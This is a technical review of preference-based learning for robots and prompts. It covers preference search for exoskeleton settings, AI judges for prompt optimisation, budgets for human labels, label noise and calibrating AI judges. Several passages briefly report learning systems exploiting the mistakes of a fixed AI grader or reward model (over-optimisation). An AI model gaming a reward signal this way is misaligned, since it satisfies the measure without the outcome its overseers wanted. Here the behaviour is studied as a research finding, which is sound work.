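| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | 5 | 6 | 20 comparisons | won 90.7% of comparisons with random settings |

The 2019 study also tuned two settings at once, but with only one person. In the 2020 study, the chosen gait won all four comparisons for four people, three for another and one for the sixth. Four comparisons are weak evidence about any one person, since a gait no better than random would win all four one time in 16. But the total of 20 wins out of 24 is hard to explain by luck.

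Liu and colleagues give the number of validation comparisons per search as two in one place and five in another. Their best result for one person, 96.7 per cent, is 29 out of 30, which fits five comparisons after each of that person's six searches. The overall figure would then be 136 out of 150.

The studies treated ties differently. In the 2020 study, an answer of "no preference" added nothing to the data. Liu and colleagues counted it as one vote for each option. This left the average estimate unchanged but reduced the uncertainty, so the program moved on to another pair. Their approach seems better, because a tie is evidence that two settings are about equally good.

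Beating random settings is weak evidence that a search worked, even when those settings stay within a sensible range. Liu and colleagues found that people chose the optimised setting less often when the random one resembled it. A maker would rather know whether the optimised setting beats the factory one. In one case from *Shortcomings of human-in-the-loop optimization of an ankle-foot prosthesis emulator*, a person with a prosthesis compared five control settings at a time in a search for comfort, and at the end ranked the starting setting above the optimised one. The robot's owner should therefore include the original gait in the final comparison.

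An exoskeleton user might also tune the device without an algorithm. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, 11 healthy people adjusted four settings themselves until they were satisfied. They took 10.9 minutes on average and tried about 30 combinations. An algorithmic search by Liu and colleagues took about 21 minutes for six settings, including validation. These times show that an algorithm needs to outperform manual tuning as well as a random setting, but they don't show which approach is better because the devices and tasks differed. Manual tuning works best when the user can feel what each setting does. An algorithm is more useful when the settings interact, or when the person judging the gait cannot feel it, like the robot's owner.

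These studies also show why one setting won't suit everyone. Two wearers in the 2020 study had opposite preferences. A measure that favours keeping the body's weight over the supporting foot predicted all of one person's validation choices, while a measure that favours more dynamic walking predicted all of the other's.

### Choosing prompts for a closed model

Prompts for a closed language model don't lie along a scale as controller settings do. Lin, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback*, get round this with an embedding, a list of numbers from another language model that represents a text's meaning. Prompts with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so an answer about one prompt again says something about others. The search works as follows:

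1. A language model writes a large set of candidate prompts, either by rewording the user's first attempt or by guessing the instruction behind a few examples.
2. A small neural network learns to predict each prompt's utility from its embedding. It fits the comparisons so far under the Bradley-Terry model.
3. The first prompt in the next pair is the one with the highest predicted utility.
4. The second is the one with the highest predicted utility plus a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus is large for prompts that differ both from those already compared and from the first prompt.
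5. The closed model answers with each prompt, and the user picks the better answer.

At the end, the program recommends the prompt with the highest predicted utility among those it has shown. The uncertainty bonus affects only the second prompt, so a bonus that is too large does little harm. In an experiment that varied the bonus, removing it made the results worse, and so did choosing both prompts at random.

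Despite the title, these experiments used automated judges instead of people. In the main test, on 30 small language tasks, a simulated judge compared the accuracy of two instructions on a set of test questions, then chose between them at random with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula. In a task to name the larger of two animals, the program began with "choose the second animal in each pair", which was right 30 per cent of the time. After 60 comparisons it had an instruction that scored 55 per cent, and after 120 it had an instruction to choose the larger animal, which scored 100 per cent. Of two further tests, one used a measure of similarity to a target image as the judge, and the other used a reward model.

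Some of these searches were long because the simulated judge was unreliable. If the accuracies went into the formula unscaled, the judge chose an instruction with 90 per cent accuracy over one with 70 per cent only 55 per cent of the time. A person might do better when the difference is obvious. But a person usually sees only one answer from each prompt, and a poor prompt can produce a good answer by luck, whereas the simulated judge used average accuracy over many questions. The results show that the selection rule works in principle, but they don't show how many comparisons a real user would need to make.

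*LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) replaces the person with an AI judge. It uses Double Thompson Sampling, a dueling-bandit method, to pick pairs of prompts from a pool that starts with 20. It doesn't assume that similar prompts have similar utility, so it learns about each prompt only from that prompt's own comparisons. From time to time, it uses a language model to rewrite the leading prompt and adds the rewrites to the pool. In tests on 16 reasoning tasks, replacing the ten weakest prompts with rewrites of the leader significantly improved results on eight and made none worse.

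With Llama-3.3-70B as the judge, the program found the most accurate prompt on 13 of the 16 tasks among methods that had no correct answers to learn from. Many of the leads were under two percentage points, but on Web of Lies, a logic puzzle about who is telling the truth, its prompt reached 94 per cent accuracy, against 86 for the next best method.

The main obstacle was the judge. When two prompts gave different answers, it had to decide which was right:

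| Task | Llama-3.3-70B chose correctly | Claude 4.5 Sonnet chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | 59% | 87% |
| Tracking-7 | 89% | 98% |
| Web of Lies | 85% | 99% |

On the Geometric task, with Llama as the judge, the leading prompt stayed between sixth and eighth place out of 20 no matter how many rounds the search ran. With a perfect judge, the search found the best prompt by the fourth round. More comparisons average out random mistakes, but they can't correct a judge that consistently prefers the wrong kind of answer. Switching the judge to Claude raised accuracy on this task above the main rival method's.

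The selection rule made less difference in the tests on open questions than the judge made on Geometric. After 15 rounds of 50 comparisons each, the prompts found with the selection rule scored between 0.04 and 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale than those found by comparing random pairs. An AI judge can easily make 750 comparisons, but that is far too many for most users.

Llama also graded the answers in these tests, so its grades might have been biased towards prompts selected using its own judgements. Wu and colleagues had four other models regrade a sample, and all four still preferred their method to the main rival. Ten students also compared 20 pairs of answers that Llama had scored differently, and agreed with Llama 87 per cent of the time on average. Their agreement supports the final grades, but people played no part in the search.

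A language model could also choose the next pair to compare. In *Beyond Numeric Rewards* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo quickly included the best option in its comparisons but kept comparing the leading options without settling on one. Misleading early results could also make it persist with weak options. Newer models may do better, as GPT-4 Turbo is now several generations old. Letting a bandit algorithm choose the pairs avoids the problem either way.

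### Editing programs and decision trees

If a program controls the robot, the search can change its structure as well as its numbers. A simple search repeats four steps:

1. Propose an edit, such as a new test that makes the robot turn when a chair is within half a metre.
2. Run the old and new versions from the same starting position.
3. Ask the owner which walk she prefers.
4. Keep the winner and propose another edit.

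A random edit might replace a threshold, read a different sensor, swap two branches of a tree or delete a line. Many such edits stop the program from running, and others change a branch that the robot never reaches. A computer can test each new version in simulation and reject those that fail to run or never act differently from the old one, so that the owner sees only edits that change the behaviour.

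Even then, judging each edit by a single comparison can make the robot worse. Suppose one edit in ten is an improvement and wins 60 per cent of its comparisons, while the other nine are harmful and win 40 per cent. Out of 100 edits, the owner would keep about 6 good ones and 36 bad ones. If she judged each edit by the majority of 67 comparisons, she would keep about 9 or 10 good ones and 4 or 5 bad ones, but she would have to make 6,700 comparisons.

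Better proposals solve this with fewer answers. If half of 100 proposed edits were improvements, a single vote on each would keep 30 good edits and 20 bad ones. This is the main reason to let a language model propose edits. It can read the program, write code that is likely to run, and aim each change at a particular fault. It can still misjudge how an edit will affect the robot, so the comparison remains necessary.

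The loop also discards the losing version permanently, although it may have lost by bad luck. Wu and colleagues think this explains the weaker results of the main method they compare against, which applies the same loop to prompts. Keeping several versions in a pool allows one that lost by bad luck to be tried again. The pool scored 94 per cent on Web of Lies, against 82 for the loop, but it did worse than the loop on Geometric, where Llama's choices were little better than guesses.

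A good structural edit can lose its first comparison because of a badly chosen threshold. The rule about chairs, for example, might be useful at half a metre and harmful at two metres. It is sensible to tune the thresholds before judging the edit, either in simulation or by treating them as controller settings and using preferential Bayesian optimisation.

The exoskeleton studies partly tested this approach with people, who judged hand-designed controllers by the walking they produced, but the search changed only the controllers' settings, not their structure. Marton's and Hu's groups trained trees and softened programs whose scores came from numerical rewards, so those scores don't show how well an owner could steer such edits with her votes.

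### Written feedback

A vote for the old version shows that an edit failed, but not why. If the owner writes "it slows down too late before the rug", a language model can look for the lines that control speed near obstacles. The exoskeleton wearers gave a simple form of such feedback. They could suggest changing one of six settings, in either direction, by one of two amounts. That makes 24 possible changes, so a suggestion carries up to 4.6 bits of information, compared with at most one bit for a vote between two options.

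In both of Tucker's studies, adding suggestions made simulated searches faster. However, the simulated users based their suggestions on the true utility, which a real wearer can only guess. The search algorithm also counts a suggested gait as better before anyone has walked with it. For this reason, the 2019 version can give suggestions less weight than comparisons. Written feedback on a program needs similar caution, because the owner may describe the fault correctly but be wrong about how to fix it.

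Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested longer critiques. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote AI alignment research plans. A stronger Claude model stood in for the human expert and gave each text a written critique and a score. Ye and Benton first trained each of the two writing models directly on the scores, which took on the order of 100,000 graded texts, and used the resulting improvement as the benchmark.

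A prompt search used the critiques to revise the writer's instructions, with hundreds to thousands of graded texts. It achieved none of the improvement for stories and 25 per cent of it for research plans. Fine-tuning a reward model on the full critiques and training the writer against it worked much better. For stories, this achieved about 80 per cent of the improvement with up to 20 times fewer graded texts than direct training. Reward models trained only on the scores were easier for the writer to exploit.

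The critiques evidently contained useful information that the scores lacked, but revising a prompt made little use of it. One prompt search on two tasks can't establish a general limit, and criticism may improve programs more than stories, because a fault in a program's behaviour can often be traced to a particular line. Still, the result gives customers of closed models, who can't train the weights, reason to expect modest gains on open-ended writing. The AI expert also wrote thousands of critiques. A person would take much longer to write a critique than to cast a vote, so written feedback is probably best kept for cases where the search has stopped improving.

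### Which search suits which policy

| What can change | Suitable method | Judges in the tests | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about six numerical settings | Preferential Bayesian optimisation | Groups of 3 to 6 people | Assumes a smooth utility; the chosen settings mostly faced random ones |
| A few settings whose effects the user can feel | Tuning by hand | 11 people | Harder when settings interact or the judge only watches |
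| Choice among many ready-made prompts | Predicted utility with an uncertainty bonus | Simulations | Can take over 100 answers; can't improve on the best candidate |
| Prompts open to rewriting | Bandit search over a growing pool | An AI model | Needs hundreds of comparisons; follows the judge's mistakes |
| Thresholds in a small, fixed tree | Preferential Bayesian optimisation | Indirect evidence from exoskeletons | Behaviour may jump when a threshold moves |
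| The structure of a tree or program | Edits by a language model, screened in simulation and then compared | Indirect evidence from prompts | Single votes let bad edits through; new thresholds need tuning |

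## Estimating how many judgements are needed

Before she collects a single vote, the robot's owner can estimate how many a method will use:

judgements = updates × pairs per update × votes per pair

An update is a change to the policy based on new answers. A method that collects every comparison before training counts as making one update with many pairs.

In the robot benchmark of *SP3O*, each method made 100 updates, with 50 simulated votes on each pair:

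- ZPG: 100 × 25 × 50 = 125,000 judgements
- Online DPO: 100 × 45 × 50 = 225,000 judgements

At ten seconds per judgement, labelling would take about 350 hours for ZPG and 625 for online DPO. The total is far larger with the short segments that SP3O itself uses. With 1,000-step runs, it needs judgements on 2,250 pairs of 20-step segments per update, or 11.25 million pairs in total. Even at three seconds each, these would take over 9,000 hours.

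Ten seconds per judgement suits the owner's robot, which crosses the room in about that time, so she can watch two crossings side by side. That is too short for the longest runs in the benchmark. In the simulated robotics tasks of Christiano and colleagues, 1.5 seconds of video covered 15 to 60 time steps. At those speeds, a run of 1,000 steps lasts 25 to 100 seconds, and ZPG's judgements would take about 870 to 3,500 hours.

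A simulated judge answers instantly, so researchers can set the number of votes per pair as high as they like. A person who watches the same two walks 50 times will mostly repeat her first answer, so 50 independent votes require 50 people. Each ZPG update also requires 1,250 votes before it can run. Fifty people voting at the same time could supply them in about four minutes and complete all 100 updates in seven hours, while the owner alone would need three and a half hours per update.

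The learner may also learn less from human labels than from simulated ones. On Christiano and colleagues' robotics tasks, human labels were usually 50–100% as useful as simulated labels, so an estimate of the number needed based on simulation may have to be doubled.

### One vote on many pairs, or many votes on one

The votes per pair are often the easiest part of the bill to cut. Suppose a method averages the votes to estimate how often a changed gait beats the current one. Let S² be the variance of the true win rate from one pair of walks to the next, and V the variance of a single vote. With n pairs and m votes on each, the variance of the estimate is

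(S² + V/m) / n

For a fixed total of B = n × m judgements, this equals (m × S² + V)/B, which is lowest when m is 1. Suppose the changed gait wins 80 per cent of votes on half the pairs and 40 per cent on the rest. Fifty votes on one pair give a typical error of 21 percentage points, while one vote on each of 50 pairs gives 7 points.

With one vote per pair, the benchmark would need only 2,500 judgements for ZPG, or seven hours, and 4,500 for online DPO. But ZPG's conversion of vote shares doesn't work with single votes, so Sign-SZPO would be more suitable. Saving judgements this way also takes more robot time, because more pairs require more walks.

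### Hours and money

The time per judgement depends mainly on how much the judge has to watch or read. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) found that people took 419 seconds on average to choose between two long answers to deliberately difficult questions. At $15 an hour, the average rate that *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) paid its online raters, one such choice costs $1.75. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), specialists made 1,530 pairwise judgements and 1,539 scores against a checklist in 242 hours, which the researchers valued at $48,500. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build reward models for language models, reports a wide range of times per judgement for its trained annotators.

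| What people judged | Time per judgement | Cost per judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Video clips of 1 to 2 seconds | 3 to 5 seconds | 0.7 cents, at the US minimum wage in 2017 |
| Pairs of answers for Skywork | 10 seconds to 5 minutes | 10 to 70 cents |
| Long answers to difficult questions | 7 minutes | $1.75, at $15 an hour |
| Specialist work, pairs and checklists combined | about 5 minutes | about $16 |

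At these rates, 125,000 judgements could cost from $900 to $2 million. Time can be a tighter limit than money. Skywork's team of fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, so 125,000 would have taken them 42 to 63 weeks.

Asking several questions about the same pair takes less time than showing a new pair for each question. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), people compared two robot videos separately on speed, smoothness, hygiene and other qualities. Each label took them a little over half as long as a single overall verdict. In the study of long answers, people who also marked the passages they liked and disliked took 9 per cent longer, and each comparison produced about ten training pairs instead of one.

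### Label counts across studies

Recent robot studies with real people have used far fewer labels than the simulated benchmarks. Torne and colleagues collected 239 to 325 comparisons for each of four tasks on a real robot arm. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) taught a simulated vehicle to avoid obstacles using 350 comparisons with reasons attached. In *CLARIFY* (2025), the researchers themselves judged 20 to 100 pairs of 1.5-second robot segments per training run. *CRED* (2026) estimated a reward function with four weights by asking each participant only six questions per task.

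Language-model studies use more judgements. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained models on up to 12,000 human comparisons. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used fewer than 20,000 labels to match a model trained on 200,000. The labels came from a large reward model trained on human choices.

| Study | Method | Size of policy | Labels | Judge |
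|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, robots | Reward model | Small network | 700 | Mostly contractors |
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari | Reward model | Image-reading network | 5,500 | Contractors |
| Tucker and colleagues, 2020 | Preference search | 6 settings | 30 trials each | Exoskeleton wearers |
| *CRED* | Estimated reward weights | 4 reward weights | 6 per task each | Study participants |
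| *CLARIFY* | Preference learning from segments | Neural network | 20–100 per run | The researchers |
| Nayak and colleagues | Reward model plus task reward | Neural network | 350 | People |
| Torne and colleagues | Reward model with several scores | Billions of weights | 239–325 pairs, several labels each | People |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Imitation, then DPO | 7–8 billion weights | 76–12,000 | People, from existing datasets |
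| *SP3O* benchmark, ZPG | Zeroth-order | About 5,000–11,000 weights | 125,000 | Simulation |
| *SP3O* benchmark, online DPO | Gradient | About 5,000–11,000 weights | 225,000 | Simulation |
| Zhang and Ying, Sign-SZPO | Zeroth-order | About 6,000 weights | 101,000 | Simulation |
| Asghari and colleagues | Reward model, updated continually | 9 billion weights | Under 20,000 | AI model |

Only the two benchmark rows from *SP3O* are directly comparable, because both methods trained the same robots from random weights with the same number of runs. The other rows differ in task, starting point and standard of success. For instance, Nayak and colleagues' vehicle also learned from a hand-written task reward.

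The nearly 200-fold difference in the table does not measure the relative efficiency of Christiano and colleagues' method and ZPG, because the two studies used judgements differently, although both trained small networks on simulated robots. Christiano and colleagues' judges saw less than 1 per cent of what the agent did, and the reward model scored the rest. In the benchmark, the judge compared every run. Christiano and colleagues treated human time as scarce and simulation as plentiful, while the benchmark fixed the number of runs and used votes freely.

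### What the answers have to determine

The number of labels needed is better estimated from how much information the answers must provide than from the number of weights in the policy. At one bit per choice, the six answers in *CRED* can distinguish at most 64 reward functions. Picking one gait out of a million takes at least 20 answers, which is in line with the 30 trials that Tucker and colleagues used to tune six exoskeleton settings.

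Christiano and colleagues needed only 700 answers to train a network with 6,000 weights because the answers had to determine the reward, not the weights. Once the reward model could distinguish good movement from bad, the robot learned the weights by practising in simulation. A zeroth-order method without a reward model needs the judge's answers to choose every change of direction.

The number of judgements needed also depends on how precise the result must be. Cercola and colleagues allowed 4,000 comparisons to find the lowest point of the ten-dimensional Rosenbrock function. Preferential Bayesian optimisation ran out of memory after 650, while their neural reward model used all 4,000. Tuning an exoskeleton takes far fewer comparisons because the wearer wants a comfortable gait, not the exact optimum.

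### Close policies and good starting points

Close policies need more votes. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if the difference in return Δ is small, the number of votes that makes the majority right 95 per cent of the time is

n ≈ 11/Δ²

Detecting a difference of 0.1 therefore takes about 1,100 votes. An owner who plans from her first, easy comparisons will underestimate how many votes the last improvements need. Zeroth-order methods, which test small changes, have this problem from the start.

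The unit of return depends on how accurate the judge is, so using this formula requires a pilot test first. In the *SP3O* benchmark, the researchers set the accuracy themselves, so that for whole runs, a difference of 0.1 in average reward per step gave the better run a 73 per cent chance of winning each vote. With a less accurate judge, the same benchmark would have needed more judgements.

A good starting policy reduces the number of judgements needed because they only have to correct it. Torne and colleagues began with π0.5, a pretrained robot-control model, and on three of their four tasks they also had 100 to 148 demonstrations. Imitation without preferences succeeded in 31 per cent of trials on average, while their full method reached 75 per cent. A few hundred pairs therefore produced a large gain, but the robot did not learn to move from scratch using those pairs.

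The same study also tested whether extra labels alone could explain the gain. Policies trained on single overall verdicts succeeded in 34 per cent of trials, even with several times as many compared pairs. Some of this gap comes from a task that tested whether a user could direct a cube to a chosen bowl, which suits a policy with separate scores. Without that task, policies with separate scores average 73 per cent and those trained on overall verdicts average 39 per cent. The exact gap is uncertain because each method had only 20 trials per task, but more specific questions evidently helped more than extra labels.

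A capable starting model can also get worse before it gets better. Banerjee and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on human comparisons of summaries. An AI judge preferred its summaries to the reference ones 41 per cent of the time before training, 20 per cent after 230 comparisons, 42 per cent after 6,000 and 53 per cent after 12,000. They suggest that a small training set damages an existing skill before there is enough data to improve it. Stopping after a few hundred labels here would have produced a worse model than not training.

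### Using each label more than once

A reward model can use an old comparison as long as the judge's taste stays the same. Nayak and colleagues trained theirs once on the 350 comparisons, then used it at every step of policy training. Christiano and colleagues kept collecting labels but repeatedly trained the Atari reward model on only the latest 3,000. Dropping older labels kept the model focused on the agent's current behaviour.

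Asghari and colleagues get more from each label by using the reward model to compare answers in pairs that nobody has labelled. For every 64 choices the judge makes, their method trains the language model on about 256 pairs of answers, only 64 of which the judge has seen. The reward model forms the other pairs from the answers it scores highest and lowest. The tenfold reduction in labels comes from this online training, better choice of questions, and a small adjustment that keeps training from collapsing. The thousandfold reduction at a million labels is an extrapolation.

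Comparisons of small changes are harder to reuse. If the owner prefers a gait with a slightly longer step, the learner can use her answer to choose which way to move from the current parameters. After several updates, the same change might make the robot stumble. In the *SP3O* benchmark, ZPG therefore used each batch of labels for one pass, while the gradient methods made five passes. Momentum keeps some of the old direction, but the learner still needs new labels for each update.

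Stored preferences can also save computing time. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a language model writes candidate reward functions for a racing game. The system checks each candidate against preferences from earlier rounds before training an agent with it.

### Ways to reduce the bill

Searching fewer parameters requires the fewest judgements when a few settings control the behaviour that matters. The owner can tune step length and knee height in an evening, but she can't fix a fault that neither setting affects. Starting from imitation suits larger policies if someone can supply good demonstrations.

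If the policy has no usable gradient, a reward model can take the owner's place during the search:

1. The owner compares short clips from a varied set of gaits.
2. A program fits a reward model to most of her answers and tests it on the rest.
3. The gradient-free search runs each changed policy and compares the predicted returns.
4. After a limited number of updates, the owner judges clips from the new gaits, and the program refits the model.

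The policy can be a decision tree or a program, since only the reward model needs gradients. The reward model gives the same walk the same score every time, so one calculation replaces 50 votes. However, the robot still has to walk, and ZPG's 100 updates used 1,000 runs. At ten seconds each, those runs take nearly three hours, not counting the time to reset the robot.

Akrour and colleagues' maze robot used this combination in 2011. Asghari and colleagues could not train language models without a reward model to match the version that had one. Their methods used gradients, so this result supports the gradient-free case only indirectly.

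The refits in step 4 are essential because a search can exploit the reward model's mistakes. When Ye and Benton trained two language models against a weak AI grader that they never updated, they achieved 8 per cent of the possible improvement for stories and 39 per cent for research plans. Fine-tuning the grader on fresh expert feedback achieved all of it. For stories, this took a third as many expert-graded texts as direct training, and for research plans a tenth as many. When they updated the grader only through its prompt, most of the expert's effort went into detecting over-optimisation and choosing between graders. An estimate that counts only the training labels is therefore too low.

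An AI judge can cut the cost much further. Banerjee and colleagues put a human comparison at $1.30 and an AI-generated one at 1 to 2 cents, including the cost of writing both answers and taking 32 votes. For $400, a developer could buy 307 human comparisons or about 39,000 AI ones for training a helpful assistant. At every budget up to $1,000, the AI data did at least as well as the human data. At $13,000, human data beat the best AI result on helpfulness for two of the three models, but never on summaries.

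The crossover depends heavily on the price of human work. At Skywork's lowest price of 10 cents, the 10,000 comparisons in the $13,000 test would cost $1,000, and human data would already lead for those two models. The final grader was also an AI model, which may favour training data from other AI models. It agreed with each of two researchers about as often as they agreed with each other, but the researchers checked only 50 comparisons per task.

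Mixing human and AI data in one training set didn't help. With Llama-3.1-8B on summaries, the mixtures won 52 to 56 per cent of comparisons, against 59 for human data alone and 72 for AI data alone. Human labels are probably more useful for checking the AI judge than for mixing with its labels. In the Gran Turismo system, the AI compares every pair of agents in a round and a person reviews only the best one. With eight agents, that is 28 AI comparisons for one human review. The owner could audit 100 of an AI judge's verdicts to estimate how often she agrees with it. If she agrees with 80, the true rate is probably between 72 and 88 per cent. Auditing 400 would halve the margin of error.

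For a robot that already walks, the owner might start with this budget:

| Purpose | Judgements | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Clips to fit the reward model | 700 at 4 seconds | 47 minutes |
| Three updates of the reward model | 300 at 4 seconds | 20 minutes |
| Final gait against the original | 67 at 10 seconds | 11 minutes |

The figure of 700 comes from simulated robots, so a real robot may need more. A pilot of 50 comparisons, with some pairs repeated on another day, would show how long she takes and how often she contradicts herself. If she takes eight seconds per clip or reverses a third of her answers, she should revise the budget before the robot starts training.

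## Checking that the learned policy is what people wanted

A robot's gait can win most of its comparisons and still not be the one its owner wanted. She may have answered carelessly, the comparisons may not have included a rare fall, or an AI judge may have rated the walks incorrectly. Each of these failures needs its own test, because a gait can pass one test and fail another.

### Which labelling errors matter

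Yu works out what wrong labels do to a policy that learns directly from comparisons. Count a win as +1 and a loss as −1, and let q be the probability that the judge gets a pair wrong. The average label for the better run is then

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−1) = 1 − 2q

If labels flip independently with the same probability q for every pair, the average label shrinks by the same factor for every pair. At q = 0.25, it falls from 1 to 0.5. The average update still points in the right direction but is half as large. Each label varies as much as before, so it takes about four times as many labels to reach the same precision.

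Errors that occur mainly near ties do less damage, because mistakes on close pairs matter little and clear pairs keep almost their full weight. Position bias, the habit of choosing whichever run appears first, doesn't change the average update as long as the viewing order is unrelated to the robot's actions. It favours good and bad actions equally often, so it only adds noise.

Yu tested this on LunarLander with about a quarter of the labels wrong, both with and without the comparison critic:

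| Labels | Final return, no critic | Final return, with critic |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 262 | 258 |
| Independent flips | 70 | 259 |
| Errors near ties | 258 | 261 |
| Position bias | 250 | 263 |

The critic works well here, but not on every task. Extra noise can ruin a run even when the average update is correct. On Acrobot, where a two-part arm has to swing itself upright, the score with the critic fell from −86 to −142 under position bias because one run in ten failed badly.

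The result for near ties also requires q to stay below one half. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, broke this condition by reversing every label on the pairs whose predicted returns were closest. They trained reward models with RIME, a method that tries to filter out wrong labels. With 30 per cent of labels wrong, the HalfCheetah score was 182 when the close pairs were reversed and 473 when labels were flipped independently. On a walking task, however, reversing the close pairs did less harm than independent flips. Methods without a filter often beat RIME, so the owner shouldn't rely on software to filter out her wrong labels.

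The overall error rate can also overstate the harm to the policy. A small vision-language model got 46 per cent of its comparisons wrong on CartPole, a pole-balancing task, yet the policy it trained scored −201. When the same share of labels was flipped independently, the policy scored −2,237. Most of the model's mistakes were on pairs of similar images. On a harder task, in which a robot arm pushes a football into a goal, a policy trained with a similar error rate could not get the ball in.

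The owner needs to know which pairs she gets wrong. She can mix some pairs with an obvious answer into each session and repeat others with the sides swapped. If she gets obvious pairs wrong, she has reason to discard the session. If her answers change when the sides are swapped, the program should randomise which gait appears on which side. Suppose the program always shows the new gait on the left, and she picks the left one without thinking in a fifth of comparisons. A new gait that is exactly as good as the old one then wins 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60 per cent of comparisons.

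### How consistent real judges are

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people chose between two AI answers to questions they had previously asked. Only one answer used stored personal information. Three days later, ten of these people judged 75 pairs again and preferred the same answer 68 per cent of the time. The figure was 74 per cent when they had first called one answer much better and 59 per cent when they had called it slightly better.

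Suppose each person has a fixed preference and answers wrongly with probability q, independently each time. They then give the same answer twice with probability (1 − q)² + q², so a repeat rate of 68 per cent implies an error rate of 20 per cent. The error rate is 15 per cent for strong preferences and 29 per cent for slight ones. People therefore make more errors on close pairs, as in Yu's milder case, but also a fair number on clear ones. The sample is small, and some participants may have changed their minds.

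By the same calculation, an AI judge that always picked the option this person actually prefers would match only 80 per cent of her answers, so 80 per cent is a fair standard for an AI judge.

People agree more often about robot videos. For *R2S-Eval* (2026), three annotators judged 200 pairs of videos in each of two settings, without knowing which policy each video showed. All three chose the same video for 78.5 per cent of pairs in one setting and 80 per cent in the other, so two annotators agreed on average about 86 per cent of the time. A third of the pairs showed one success and one failure, and were probably easy to judge.

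Errors from inconsistent raters don't always cancel out. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often give an answer when they have no preference. When they removed highly inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The average rating moved by 13 points out of 100, so the inconsistent raters must have leaned one way. A developer who excludes such raters should choose the exclusion rule before seeing which policy it favours.

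Raters can give consistent answers that aren't useful, though. A rater who thinks "smooth" means "slow" will make the same choices each time she is asked. Asking her to explain a few of them would reveal the misunderstanding, and rewording the question would fix it.

### When people and the reward function disagree

Most preference learning experiments use simulated judges, but real people often give different answers. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained the same method on labels from simulated judges and on labels from people. The average score over seven datasets was 78.6 with simulated judges and 75.5 with people, but on one walking dataset the score fell from 108 to 91.

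*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) attributes all of the disagreement between human labels and the reward function to human error in two datasets where a simulated robot hand manipulates a pen. The labels contradicted the reward function in 60 per cent of cases in one dataset and 55 per cent in the other. Random labels would contradict it only half the time, so people may have been judging something that the reward function measured badly or left out.

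Human labels and the reward function sometimes disagree about which behaviour is better. In *Preference Transformer* (2023), people noticed whether a four-legged robot in a maze was heading in the right direction, which the simulated judge did not detect. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes humanoid tasks whose reward function favours upright forward movement that raters did not regard as walking. On other tasks the reward was the better guide, because people find it hard to judge speed by eye. When labels and reward disagree, someone should watch a sample of the clips before deciding which to correct.

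### Frequent wins and rare disasters

A policy can fail even if every label is right. The brisk gait falls down the stairs once in ten walks, and its average return is −1.1, against 0 for the cautious gait. A perfect judge still prefers the brisk gait in 90 per cent of comparisons. Its average label is 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8, so training on comparisons strongly favours it, and it would also pass a final test that counts wins.

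Ordinary randomness seldom causes this problem, and the main danger is a rare, large loss. Yu generated 300 small tasks in which only the policy's own choices were random, and the comparisons put 2.1 per cent of action pairs in the wrong order.

The owner therefore has to count falls separately. If a fall scores −20 and a good walk scores +1, the brisk gait breaks even when it falls once in 21 walks, or 4.8 per cent of the time. She needs 62 walks without a fall to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is lower. If her plan allows one fall, she needs 98 walks. If a fall counts 200 times as much as a good walk, she needs about 600 walks without a fall, which are more practical to run in a simulator.

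She also has to decide how bad a fall is, since comparisons of single walks barely reveal it. One way is to ask her to compare complete gaits, such as one that always shuffles and one that strides but falls once in 50 walks. Her answers can set a penalty for falls in the reward model or a limit on falls that every candidate has to meet.

### An AI judge that passed its calibration

Yu's LunarLeft experiment adds to LunarLander the requirement that the lander finish on the left half of the pad. The original reward function does not include this requirement. The true objective subtracts 80 points if the lander ends up on the right without crashing. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite received the requirement in words and, every 20 steps, ranked text descriptions of how each flight continued.

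Before training, Yu checked that the judge applied the requirement correctly. It picked the left landing in 98 per cent of pairs with one landing on each side, but all five policies trained with it crashed in every episode.

The calibration had covered the distinction Yu cared about, but not the pairs of crashes that dominate early training. The descriptions left out speed and whether the legs had touched the ground, so the judge could not tell a near-landing from a high-speed impact. Yu added these details and trained five more policies:

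| Training signal | Landed | Crashed | Ended on the left, excluding crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 81% | 5% | 52% |
| True objective as a reward | 71% | 5% | 67% |
| Error-free comparisons every 20 steps | 92% | 2% | 80% |
| AI judge, first descriptions | 0% | 100% | – |
| AI judge, better descriptions | 27% | 30% | 99% |

The policy did learn the requirement from the judge, but most flights still didn't land. The other 43 per cent ran out of time. Better descriptions had raised the judge's accuracy in comparing clearly different crashes only from 74 to 78 per cent, and its accuracy on similar ones stayed near chance.

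A user wants landers that land on the left, so the share that ended on the left, though it looks impressive, is not enough to judge the policies. Policies trained with the judge landed on the left in at most 27 per cent of episodes. If landings were on the left as often as other endings without a crash, policies trained on the original reward did better, at roughly 42 per cent, even though that reward ignored the left-side requirement. The landing rate with the judge also varied greatly between the five runs.

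A calibration set should include pairs from early, middle and late policies, with the judge's results reported separately for pairs with two failures, two successes, or one of each. If the judge is near chance on the early pairs, a person can judge them instead, or training can start from a policy that already lands sometimes.

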